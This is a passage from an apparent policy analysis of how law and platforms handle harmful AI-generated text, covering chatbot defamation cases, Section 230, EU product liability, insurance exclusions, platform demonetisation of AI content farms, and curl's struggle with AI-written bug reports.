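Removal deadlines create a different danger, because platforms may delete lawful posts to be safe. Suppose a platform thinks a reported image is unlawful with probability *p*. Leaving an unlawful image up costs it *L* on average, and deleting a lawful one costs it *V* in lost goodwill. Deletion is the cheaper choice when

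*p* > *V* / (*L* + *V*)

Under the Take It Down Act, if the FTC penalised one missed image in a thousand at the maximum rate, *L* would be about 53 dollars. If *V* is one dollar, the platform is better off deleting anything with more than about a 2% chance of being unlawful. More time would let moderators investigate and estimate *p* more accurately, but a short deadline leaves them with their first guess. The Act also protects platforms from lawsuits over images they remove in good faith, even if the images turn out to be lawful, and it sets no specific penalty for false requests.

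Experience with copyright suggests that duties to remove content can attract invalid requests. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) found that nearly 30% of the copyright removal requests it studied were of questionable validity. Most of the requests studied were automated and concerned links in search results, so the figure does not predict how often people will misuse the Take It Down Act. India's rule reduces the risk of frivolous complaints by requiring an order from a court or an official, but officials may themselves want criticism removed.

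Slow removal can also silence people. Women targeted with sexual images may leave a platform or stop speaking in public, and the copyright experiment on X suggests that without a legal duty their reports can go unanswered for weeks. Lawmakers can keep the deadline and still reduce mistaken deletions by requiring platforms to notify the person who posted and offer an appeal, as the EU's Digital Services Act does, and by penalising knowingly false reports. Platforms could also hide a disputed image at once and decide later whether to delete it. That would work well for a private photograph, but hiding a political joke until after an election would have much the same effect as deleting it.

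## Liability for harm done by generated text

Liability applies after a text has done harm. The person harmed sues, and a court decides whether somebody must pay for the harm or stop repeating the text. Unlike a ban, which lawmakers must define in advance, liability can therefore cover falsehoods that no legislator thought of, but only if the victim can identify a defendant, prove a kind of harm that the law recognises and afford the lawsuit.

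### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Facing that cost, this party will take the precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent and skip the rest. Judge Learned Hand had already used a similar comparison to define carelessness in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. On his test, a defendant who skips a precaution is negligent if

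*B* < *PL*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss.

Suppose a traveller asks a travel site's chatbot about a hotel, and the chatbot falsely replies that the manager was convicted of stealing from guests. The traveller reposts the answer on a social network, and the manager loses his job. The company that built the model is the provider, the travel site is the deployer, the social network is the platform and the traveller is the user. Each could have prevented at least part of the harm.

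To compare what checking would cost each party, assume that 5,000 of every million answers accuse a named person of a crime, and that users repost 1,000 of these accusations. Ten of the reposts are false and cost their victims 40,000 dollars each, or 400,000 dollars in total. The provider's software could compare all 5,000 accusations with their supposed sources for 500 dollars, at ten cents each. Catching eight of the ten false ones would prevent 320,000 dollars of harm. If users spent three minutes checking each accusation before reposting it, their time would be worth 1,500 dollars at thirty dollars an hour. A travel site that paid an employee five dollars to check each of the 5,000 accusations would spend 25,000 dollars. The platform cannot easily tell which posts came from a chatbot, so it would have to check accusations from everybody, but once the accused person complains it has only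 one post to examine.

With these invented numbers, the provider can prevent the false statement at the lowest cost, and the platform can limit its spread at little cost after a complaint. Checking also costs the user little, but the threat of a lawsuit may not influence someone who doesn't know the law or has no money to lose. The ranking would change if automated checks missed most errors or suppressed many true warnings about dishonest people. It would also change if the chatbot misstated the travel site's own refund policy, because the site knows that policy and the provider doesn't.

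### What a claimant must prove

Defamation is the obvious claim for the manager. In the United States, he would have to show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement of fact about him to someone else, and was at fault in doing so. For a private person, fault usually means at least negligence. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The claimant must usually also prove harm, although the law presumes it for some accusations.

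*Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025, shows how poorly these requirements can fit a chatbot. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the answer falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist found within 90 minutes that this was wrong. According to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the court rejected the claim on three grounds: a reader who knew how ChatGPT behaves and had seen its warnings would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not proved that OpenAI was at fault, and he admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

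Fault will often be the hardest of these to prove. Nobody at the provider reads the sentence before it reaches the user, so nobody there can know it is false. The Georgia court also refused to treat releasing a model that sometimes invents things as negligence in itself, since that would make a provider liable for every error, however careful it had been. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful provider would have done differently. Goldman points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which a court will judge it.

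The ruling's treatment of warnings may matter less in other cases. For example, the traveller's repost reaches people who never saw the chatbot's disclaimer. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, adds that readers may come to trust chatbots more, which would make it harder to argue that they don't take the answers as fact. Under English law, however, a claimant must show serious harm to reputation. Chatbots give different users different answers, so the claimant may not be able to show how many people saw the accusation.

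A negligence claim is more likely to succeed when the person who relied on the text also suffered the loss. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages because its chatbot had misinformed him about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The hotel manager has a weaker claim because he never used the chatbot, and courts are reluctant to compensate strangers for financial loss unless they have also suffered physical injury or damage to property.

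Under product liability, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness but must show that a defect in a product caused the harm. Courts have usually refused to treat words as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a US appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product. Claims about how software works have better prospects. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue over the design of the chatbot app Character.AI after her son's suicide, though not over the ideas its output expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling. Even if a court accepted that the travel site's chatbot had a design defect, the manager lost reputation and wages, and product liability normally covers only physical injury or property damage.

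### Section 230 and a model's own output

Section 230, the American safe harbour, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information supplied by "another information content provider". The social network in the example is therefore safe from a defamation claim over the traveller's post. The law defines a content provider as anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing the information, so whether the AI company is also safe depends on who created the accusation.

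According to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*, the lawyer Jess Miers argues that providers should be protected from liability because a model's output depends entirely on what the user asks for. Supporters can add that a model recombines other people's words, much as a search engine displays excerpts. Another argument is practical, since a provider cannot read every answer in advance and fear of lawsuits could lead it to block accurate information about people who have committed crimes.

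Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a member of Congress, rejects this reading. The magazine Reason quotes him as arguing that, to be immune, a service must not have helped create the content, and that ChatGPT creates its own. The traveller asked an ordinary question and made no accusation. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that the recombination defence fails when the false information did not exist until the chatbot produced it. People also build sentences from words they have met before, and they are still responsible for the result. The law professor Eugene Volokh adds that immunity could leave the victim with nobody to sue. These arguments seem stronger than the case for immunity when the model has invented the facts. A provider would have a better defence if its model had accurately quoted a false newspaper report.

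*Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) compares two rulings from March 2026 that make a similar distinction. Both cases involved fraudulent Facebook advertisements for shares. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text, and the judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, scammers had used the plaintiffs' likenesses in fake endorsements. The plaintiffs objected to how Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and the same judge held that Section 230 protected the company.

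Meta also argued in *Bouck* that it had not known the advertisements were fraudulent because software had reviewed them. The judge found this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to rely on software. That reasoning could help later claimants who need to prove what a company knew, though Goldman considers it superficial. The investors got past Section 230 but won no compensation, because in June the judge dismissed their case as barred by federal securities law.

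Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) warns that a platform's AI summary of its users' reviews may count as new content, but a court has accepted that a platform keeps its Section 230 protection when it uses AI for moderation. No US appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers an accusation that a chatbot made up.

Section 230 may also protect the traveller, because it covers users as well as providers. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had reposted somebody else's text. If the AI company created the accusation, the traveller could argue that she only passed on another's content, though she would not be protected for anything defamatory she added herself. The argument that makes the company liable may therefore free her from liability, even though she spread the falsehood to thousands of readers.

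### The cases so far

| Case | Disputed output | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia | Embezzlement claim against a radio host | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| *Starbuck v. Meta*, Delaware | Claim that an activist joined the Capitol riot | Settled, August 2025 |
| *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, Minnesota | Claim that the state had sued a solar company | Pending, returned to state court in January 2026 |
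| *Starbuck v. Google*, Delaware | Claims of sexual assault and other crimes | Pending, survived a motion to dismiss in July 2026 |
| *Keene v. Google*, Illinois | Claim that an author was serving a life sentence | Pending, amended complaint in October 2026 |
| Campact against xAI, Hamburg | Claim that a campaign group received state money | Preliminary injunction, September 2025 |
| Two publishers against Google, Munich | Claims of fraud and subscription traps | Preliminary injunction, May 2026, not final when reported |

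Wolf River has the most favorable facts of the American claimants. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, the company noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. Former customers explained that Google searches had turned up a settlement with the state's attorney general, but the state had never sued the company. Wolf River alleges that one customer withdrew from a $150,000 contract even after Wolf River's chief executive had explained that the information was false. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the claim as considerably stronger than earlier ones, because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and to have evidence of lost business.

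The size of the loss is less certain. Wolf River first put its damages for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated $110 million to $210 million in total. The January ruling held only that Google had asked too late to move the case to federal court.

Conservative activist Robby Starbuck settled his suit against Meta and agreed, as part of the settlement, to advise the company on political bias in its AI. The settlement sets no precedent and does not establish that Meta was legally responsible. Starbuck's suit against Google has gone further. He alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model, and his evidence includes the chatbot's output. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Judge Meghan Adams declined to discount this theory before the parties had exchanged evidence.

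*Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses the theory as a way to prove actual malice, but the theory is weak on its own. Starbuck's case depends on the chatbot having been badly wrong about him, so it is hard to see why a court should trust the same chatbot's output about its maker's intentions. Internal documents would be much better evidence, and the July ruling gives him a chance to request them.

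James Keene makes a simpler argument. He says he complained to Google in May and June 2025 and received a private apology, but that its AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above search results, kept showing false claims about him until September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) notes that he too must prove actual malice. A complaint helps because the company can no longer plead ignorance, but Keene would still have to show that Google knew the later statements were false or recklessly ignored the risk. Google relies partly on a disclaimer that AI "may include mistakes", but the parties dispute whether one appeared.

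German claimants have done better, partly because they sought a different remedy, an order to stop making a false statement, which a German court can grant without finding the defendant at fault. In LG Hamburg (2025), xAI's Grok had posted on X that the campaign group Campact received a large share of its money from federal funds. The Hamburg regional court held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by displaying it on Grok's account. xAI had offered no evidence that the statement was true.

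Google's autocomplete suggested searching for a publisher's name together with the German word for a fraud scheme, and the AI Overview for that search began with "yes" and described the publisher's supposed tricks. Its most prominent source was a law firm's warning about other companies. The regional court in Munich (LG München I, 2026) treated the overview as Google's own statement because the AI had written a new answer and only Google could influence its algorithms. Google argued that users could check the linked sources. The court answered that being able to check a statement does not normally excuse whoever made it, and that the overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to verify them. This is close to Calabresi's argument, because Google can check an overview against its sources once, while otherwise every reader has to do it.

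The court's reasoning also addresses the gap that worries Volokh, because the publishers could not sue the websites behind the overview, which had never made the accusation. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, the publishers complained on 2 February, first by letter and then through Google's online form, and a similar overview appeared on 10 February. Google faces a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each future breach of the order. The original false statements have so far cost it legal fees but no fine. Google said it would appeal, DW reported.

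Other German courts have been more favourable to Google. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable for a false overview but found the disputed one accurate in context. Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the Berlin court reasoned that users see such answers as summaries of other people's websites and that Google only supplies the technical framework. The Munich and Berlin rulings conflict over what a summary is, but a higher court could uphold both because using a competitor's trademark is a different wrong from falsely accusing someone of fraud.

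### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a person injured by a defective system can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

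These rules would greatly help someone suing over an opaque model, but they do not cover purely reputational harm. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and loss of data, except data used for any work. It does not cover financial loss alone. Only individuals can claim, which excludes companies such as Wolf River and the Munich publishers. The hotel manager could claim under the directive only if the accusation made him clinically ill.

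He would then have to show that a false sentence is a defect in the software. The directive's preamble states that information is not a product. In a 2021 case under the old directive, a newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader was injured. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Courts might decide differently about a chatbot because the software itself produces the advice, but the directive does not settle the question.

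The proposed AI Liability Directive would have been more useful to the manager. It would have kept each country's rules on fault but made it easier to obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, to link a company's fault to what its AI produced. It could therefore have helped with reputational harm wherever national law already allowed compensation for it. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022, announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year, which leaves claims like his to national law. The withdrawal makes only a modest difference to him, because he would still have had to prove fault and a travel chatbot would probably not have counted as high-risk.

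### Insurance as the price of liability

Most businesses will never face a lawsuit over generated text, but many pay for insurance against one. Suppose a travel site has a one in 2,000 chance each year of a claim that costs 200,000 dollars. The expected loss is 100 dollars a year, and an insurer that adds 40% for expenses and profit would charge 140. If a source-checking tool prevents four in five claims, the premium could fall to 28 dollars. If the tool costs 50 dollars a year, the site has a good reason to buy it, even if its owner never thinks about defamation law. In the calculation from the first section, insurance replaces an uncertain penalty, *qF*, with a definite cost, *c*.

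Many insurers would rather not offer that price. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One version removes cover only for "personal and advertising injury", the part of a general business policy that pays for libel claims. Another also removes cover for physical injury and property damage. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which applies to almost any use of AI. Insurers' interest in exclusions was still growing in July, according to Claims Journal.

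Insurers have reason to be cautious about covering AI errors, because courts have decided too few cases to show what a claim will cost, and one faulty model could produce claims against thousands of policyholders at once. Some specialist insurers do offer this cover. Armilla, for example, began selling it through Lloyd's of London in 2025. These insurers usually want to assess a system before they cover it.

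An insurance exclusion leaves the whole risk with the business, which should make a wealthy company more careful but may not do the same for a small one. If the travel site has only 50,000 dollars to lose, its expected loss without insurance is 25 dollars a year, so the 50-dollar tool is no longer worth buying, even though it would prevent 80 dollars of expected harm. Nobody appears to have measured whether exclusions have made deployers more careful or led them to use less AI.

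### Where liability runs out

Liability requires a defendant. If the traveller posted anonymously, the manager could ask an American court to order the platform to identify her, but many courts first demand evidence that the claim is sound. This requirement protects critics and whistleblowers from companies that want to unmask them. It also means the manager must pay a lawyer before knowing whether a real person is behind the account, or whether that person has any money.

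Filler poses a different problem because its harm is spread over many readers. If 100,000 people each waste four minutes on a worthless article, they lose about 200,000 dollars' worth of time, but no individual will sue over two dollars. A class action can combine small claims only if the law recognises each of them, and readers have no legal right to compensation for a worthless article. Public authorities can sometimes recover costs spread over many people, as American states did from tobacco companies, but they would first need to identify a legal wrong.

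The argument for making the provider pay is weaker for open-weight models, because their developer cannot add a source check to a copy that runs on someone else's computer, or correct it after a complaint. The Munich court's point about exclusive control over the algorithms would not apply. The new Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for defects in it. The manager can still sue the travel site if it runs an open-weight model, but if a fraudster runs one, the manager must again try to identify an anonymous defendant.

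Providers also try to pass responsibility on through their terms of use, which typically forbid deception, disclaim accuracy and cap the damages a user can recover. Some require business customers to cover the provider's legal costs. These terms don't bind the hotel manager unless he has accepted them himself. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft after its Bing search engine confused him with a convicted terrorist, but Microsoft's user agreement forced his claim into private arbitration in 2024.

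Such terms are not always enforceable, even against users. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a US appeals court refused to enforce terms that a shop had only linked to at the bottom of its web pages. In the EU, unfair terms do not bind consumers, and a company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability under the Product Liability Directive. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley doubt that providers can enforce many of their restrictions on how people use models, partly because copyright may not protect the models' parameters or output. A provider that relies on contract alone can do little about someone who got the model or its text from a third party. It can still close a customer's account without going to court, though the customer may open another.

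## Platform rules, payouts and entry costs

A platform can refuse a text, or leave it online and stop paying for it, without having to identify an anonymous deployer or prove in court that the text did harm. That makes platform rules especially useful against filler, which bans and lawsuits rarely reach.

### Four decisions about each item

When someone uploads a text, song or video, the platform decides whether to admit it, label it, recommend it and pay for it. These decisions are separate, so a platform can admit a machine-written essay but not recommend it to anyone.

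In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected the published rules of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. They found that 27 had explicit rules on AI content.

| Decision | Platforms with published rules, out of 40 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Admit | 25 apply their existing content rules to AI content; 5 add restrictions specific to AI | Stack Overflow bans AI-written answers, Yelp AI-written reviews |
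| Label | 18 | Pixiv requires a label on works made mostly by AI |
| Recommend | No separate count | Medium does not recommend fully AI-generated articles |
| Pay | 6 | Medium, Pixiv and Reddit don't let users earn money from AI content |

Most of these platforms forbid a generated text only if they would also forbid it from a person. Such rules cover scams and impersonation but allow most filler. The stricter rules come mainly from sites for creative work or shared knowledge. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, bans AI-generated answers, arguing that anyone who wanted a chatbot's answer could have asked a chatbot. When it tested a banner reminding users of the ban, moderators and users flagged fewer posts as AI-written and the number of answers did not change significantly, though some users may just have hidden their use of AI better.

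The counts cover the rules platforms publish, which may differ from the rules they enforce. They also miss rules that don't mention AI. For example, YouTube is not counted among the six platforms that restrict payment, although it already refused to pay for repetitive videos, whoever made them.

### Why a label changes little for the producer

A producer's advertising income is the number of views multiplied by the payment per view. An AI label affects neither unless viewers turn away or the platform changes its ranking or payments. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, points out that YouTube promises creators that disclosing AI will not limit their audience or their eligibility for payment. Spotify says it does not rank songs lower for responsible disclosure. Such promises make people more willing to disclose, but they also leave the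 income from filler unchanged.

Cao uses a model from the economics of used cars to show where this could lead. Suppose a careful article is worth ten dollars to its readers and costs seven to write, while a piece of filler is worth one dollar and costs a cent. If the platform cannot tell them apart, it pays the average value for both:

payment = 10*λ* + 1(1 − *λ*)

where *λ* is the share of careful articles. At 80% the payment is 8.20 dollars and careful writers make a profit. At 60% it is 6.40, so some of them give up, which lowers the share and the payment further. The platform could inspect every article, but that pays only if the reliability of the inspection (from 0 to 1) times the nine-dollar difference in value exceeds the cost of inspecting. Better models make the two kinds of article look more alike, so inspection becomes less reliable or more expensive.

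The model fits a market where every item sells for the average price. Most platforms instead pay by the view, so an article nobody reads doesn't reduce what careful writers earn. Filler lowers their income when it draws readers away, and on a large platform, whether it does depends heavily on what the platform recommends.

### The accounts of a content farm

The best available figures on content farm earnings are for video. *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat* (Dömös, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey by Kapwing, a maker of video-editing software. Kapwing examined the 100 most popular YouTube channels in each country, 15,000 in total, and found 278 that posted only AI-generated videos. Together, these channels had 63 billion views and earned an estimated $117 million a year, or about $421,000 each.

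Dividing the estimated yearly income by all the views gives 1.86 dollars per thousand views. If the income estimate is right, the true rate is higher, because some of those views date from earlier years. In September 2025 Google charged 15 cents a second for clips from its cheaper video model, Veo 3 Fast, so a 30-second clip cost 4.50 dollars. At 1.86 dollars per thousand views, the clip would break even after about 2,400 views. A web page that earned at the same rate would cover its generation cost of 1.3 cents after seven views.

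A channel that posts two such clips a day spends 3,285 dollars a year on them, less than 1% of what the average channel in the survey earned. But Kapwing looked only at the most popular channels. Suppose that one farm in a hundred does as well as they do and the other 99 earn nothing. The expected income is then 4,210 dollars a year, and the farm loses money on average if

(1 − *d*) × 4,210 < *C*

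where *d* is the chance that the platform refuses to pay it and *C* is its yearly cost. The first and last costs per item in the table are invented.

| How the farm makes each item | Cost per item | Yearly cost (*C*) | Chance of demonetisation needed to make the farm unprofitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hired person writes and edits it | $100 | $73,000 | None, since it loses money anyway |
| A model generates a 30-second clip | $4.50 | $3,285 | 22% |
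| A synthetic voice reads a generated script over stock pictures | $0.10 | $73 | 98% |

When items cost almost nothing to produce, demonetisation deters people only if it is nearly certain. The farm in the last row could lose all its advertising income and still carry on if it made 20 cents a day another way, such as from links to a shop. Propagandists do not depend on advertising income.

### Rules against mass production

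YouTube makes a penalty more likely by judging whole channels. It refuses to pay for "inauthentic" (mass-produced or repetitive) videos, and a channel can lose all its income after a few violations. If a reviewer had only a 2% chance of catching each of a farm's 100 videos, the chance of catching at least one would be 87%. YouTube can also withhold unpaid earnings. An owner who starts a new channel risks losing that one too, and has to attract enough subscribers and viewing time to qualify for payment.

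The rule concerns repetition, not the use of AI, so it doesn't require an AI detector. A channel may use the same format every week if the average viewer can clearly tell that the content differs. It may not earn money from readings of other people's articles, or from AI videos made to a generic template without the creator's own insights.

YouTube reworded the rule in July 2026. According to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026), the rule now specifically mentions repetitive AI videos, emotionally manipulative content and AI avatars that discuss sensitive topics. Tubefilter (2026) describes the change as clearer wording rather than a new policy.

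YouTube sometimes goes further than withholding payment. IBTimes UK's *Is YouTube Finally Cracking Down on AI?* counts 16 large AI channels that had disappeared or lost all their videos, with 4.7 billion views and an estimated advertising income of ten million dollars a year. That income is about 9% of Kapwing's estimate for its 278 channels. The loss is substantial for the owners, but we can't tell from the figure whether other farms took over their audience.

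Google's search engine has had a similar rule since March 2024. Its spam policy prohibits "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than to help people, whether software or humans write them. Google can rank such pages lower or drop them from its results. In April 2024 it announced that this and other changes had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%, though Google itself defined and measured that content. Graphite's finding that AI-generated articles mostly do not appear in Google is consistent with this claim.

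Yet Visokay and colleagues found that the machine-written share of the web has grown faster since early 2025 than before. One reason may be that a page costs about a cent to produce, so it is worth publishing even if it is unlikely to attract a visitor. Another may be that some pages are meant to win customers, not earn advertising income. For a roofing contractor, one customer is worth more than years of income from ads on the page.

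Websites that imitate news outlets depend on advertising, and much of it reaches them through automated auctions in which the advertiser never chooses the site. In 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found advertisements from 141 major brands on 55 AI-written news sites. Google had placed more than 90% of these advertisements. By October 2025 NewsGuard had counted over 2,000 AI-written news sites.

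Advertisers can stop funding content farms if they check where their money goes. The Association of National Advertisers, an American trade body, found in 2023 that 15% of its members' automated advertising spending went to sites built mainly to show advertisements. A year later it put the share at about 6%. The two studies covered different companies, and many of the sites had human writers, but the fall suggests that advertisers can cut off much of a farm's income without having to identify machine-written text.

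### Generated music

Music services have gone further than most platforms in acting on content because it is AI-generated, and they publish more numbers. The French service Deezer tags fully generated music and leaves it out of its recommendations. Such tracks still rose from 10% of daily uploads in January 2025 to 39% a year later, or about 60,000 a day. They accounted for only around 0.5% of streams in late 2025, and Deezer judged up to 85% of those streams fraudulent, meaning that software was playing the songs to collect royalties. Deezer does not pay for fraudulent streams. Its policy may have helped keep generated music away from listeners, who might have ignored it anyway, but it did not stop people from uploading it.

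Tidal, a smaller service, had a similar experience with demonetisation. *Tidal Bans AI Music, Moves to Delete 29 Million Slop Songs* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Tidal began labelling fully generated tracks and refusing to pay for them in the summer of 2026. In November, Tidal said that these tracks had made up over 43% of submissions in the previous 90 days. Without a figure from before the summer, it is impossible to tell whether demonetisation reduced submissions of generated tracks, but it clearly did not end them.

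Tidal's data suggest why withholding payouts may not stop people from uploading AI-generated songs. Tidal found that 96% of these songs get no plays, so most would have earned nothing under any payment rule. Uploaders are hoping that a few songs will earn money, and each extra song adds almost nothing to their costs because distributors such as DistroKid charge a flat yearly fee to send unlimited songs to many services. A song that cannot earn money on Tidal may still earn it elsewhere, and uploaders save nothing by excluding Tidal.

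Tidal has moved from deciding which tracks to pay for to deciding which to allow on the platform. From 9 December, it will delete fully AI-generated tracks and reject new ones from distributors (Boles, 2026, *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9*). Most accounts put the number of tracks at about 29 million, but *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music* (Resnikoff, 2026) gives 27 million.

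Spotify has mainly changed what it recommends. In October it stopped recommending more than 50 million songs that it considered AI-generated spam, but left them online. Since 2024 it has also paid nothing for any track with fewer than 1,000 streams in a year, which makes large catalogues of barely played songs worthless.

YouTube reportedly plans to exclude AI-made music from the royalties it pays out of premium subscriptions (Kotzer, 2026, *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music*). The uploads could still earn advertising income if they count as original. Such royalties usually come from a shared pool, so each stream of a generated song reduces what everyone else receives. If generated songs had 0.5% of the streams, as on Deezer, excluding them would raise other musicians' royalties by about 0.5%.

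Individual frauds can still be large. In 2024 American prosecutors charged the musician Michael Smith with collecting more than ten million dollars by having bots play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs, and he has since pleaded guilty.

### Caps and fees

A platform can also raise the cost of submitting an item instead of lowering the gain from it. In September 2023 Amazon limited self-publishing authors to three new books a day. That still allows 1,095 books a year, far more than anyone could write, so the cap hardly affects human authors. A bulk publisher has to open more accounts, and the added cost per book depends on what each account costs and how long it lasts. If an account costs 20 dollars in fees and false papers and survives for a year, it adds about two cents to the cost of each book. If Amazon closes the account after ten books, it adds two dollars. The cap therefore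 needs identity checks and quick enforcement to be effective. Amazon does not appear to have published any figures on what the cap achieved.

*Clarkesworld* had no such cap when machine-written stories overwhelmed it. By 20 February 2023, its editor, Neil Clarke, had received about 500 of them that month and roughly 700 genuine ones. He closed submissions, changed how he screened them and reopened in March. He decided against charging a submission fee because it would shut out writers who could not afford it.

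The economic argument for a submission fee is that honest writers are more likely to sell a story. At the 12 cents a word that *Clarkesworld* then paid, a story of 4,000 words earned 480 dollars. Suppose a competent writer has one chance in 100 of selling such a story and the sender of a machine-written one has one chance in 10,000. The writer can expect 4.80 dollars per submission and the sender about five cents, so a one-dollar fee should deter only the sender. But a beginner with one chance in 1,000 can expect just 48 cents and would be deterred too, so Clarke's objection holds even if the fee works as intended.

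Fees also lose their effect as production gets cheaper. The games shop Steam charges developers 100 dollars per game and refunds it once the game has earned 1,000 dollars. The fee was small for someone who had spent a year on a game, but it kept out many people who hadn't. Kotzer reports that generated games have nonetheless slowed Steam's review process and led the company to cancel its upcoming Next Fest, a promotional event for forthcoming games.

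### The end of curl's bug bounty

The software project curl is an unusually well-documented case of ending a payment. Its data-transfer program runs in phones, cars and games consoles, with perhaps thirty billion installations. Until early 2026, the project paid a bounty for reports of security flaws. Chatbots made it easy to write a plausible report about a flaw that did not exist, and a volunteer then had to work out that it was false. Cao cites 2025 figures in which about 20% of reports were AI-generated and only about 5% of all reports were valid.

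According to the Linux news site LWN, the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, tried milder measures first. He required people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree but did not stop the reports. On 1 February 2026 the project ended the bounty and moved its security reporting from the HackerOne platform to GitHub.

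The number of reports fell at first, but within two weeks invented ones were arriving at the new address too. Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* that it was too early to draw conclusions. The project soon decided that leaving HackerOne had been a mistake and went back, still without a bounty.

The reports changed from March. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg reported that invented flaws were no longer a problem and that 15 to 16% of reports now identified a real vulnerability. Almost all the reporters were using AI, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. By late May the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times as many as in 2024, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026).

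These figures imply about six times as many confirmed vulnerabilities as in 2025, but also nearly 80% more unconfirmed reports, because the total doubled while the unconfirmed share only fell from about 95% to 85%. Many of the unconfirmed reports still describe ordinary bugs. Somebody has to read them all, and Stenberg complains that AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines.

Improved AI tools are a more likely cause of the better quality than the end of the bounty. Stenberg asked other open-source projects, and people from more than two dozen, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, described the same trend, though not all of them had ended a bounty that February. The curl case does show that people will submit many reports without payment. Some want public credit for finding a flaw, and some want the software fixed. In the earlier calculation, *g* includes such rewards, and a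 project cannot withdraw them as easily as it can stop paying.

Good vulnerability reports were harder to limit than bad ones, because ignoring a real flaw leaves users exposed. The curl maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July, which Stenberg called possibly their best decision in a long while in a post collected with *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). They returned rested, but no company had bought a support contract to guarantee help during the break. Since 26 October they have handled minor flaws in public so that outsiders can share the work.

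In early November the curl team received 45 reports at once from an Anthropic scanning service they had asked to join. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Only one was completely wrong. So even accurate reports from a well-meaning sender can flood a project.

### Honest newcomers

Measures against mass production hurt people without a reputation most. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports complaints from people who make videos without showing their faces and say YouTube's crackdown penalises them too. YouTube also had to apologise after it withdrew payment from the channel of a man with the paralysing disease ALS, who speaks with an AI voice because he has lost his own.

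When a platform mistakes human work for AI-generated content, the error is hard to correct. Gao and colleagues found no platform that described how to appeal a decision to withhold payment for AI content, and Medium states that expulsion from its payment programme over such content is final. Only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, offered an appeal against a mistaken AI label.

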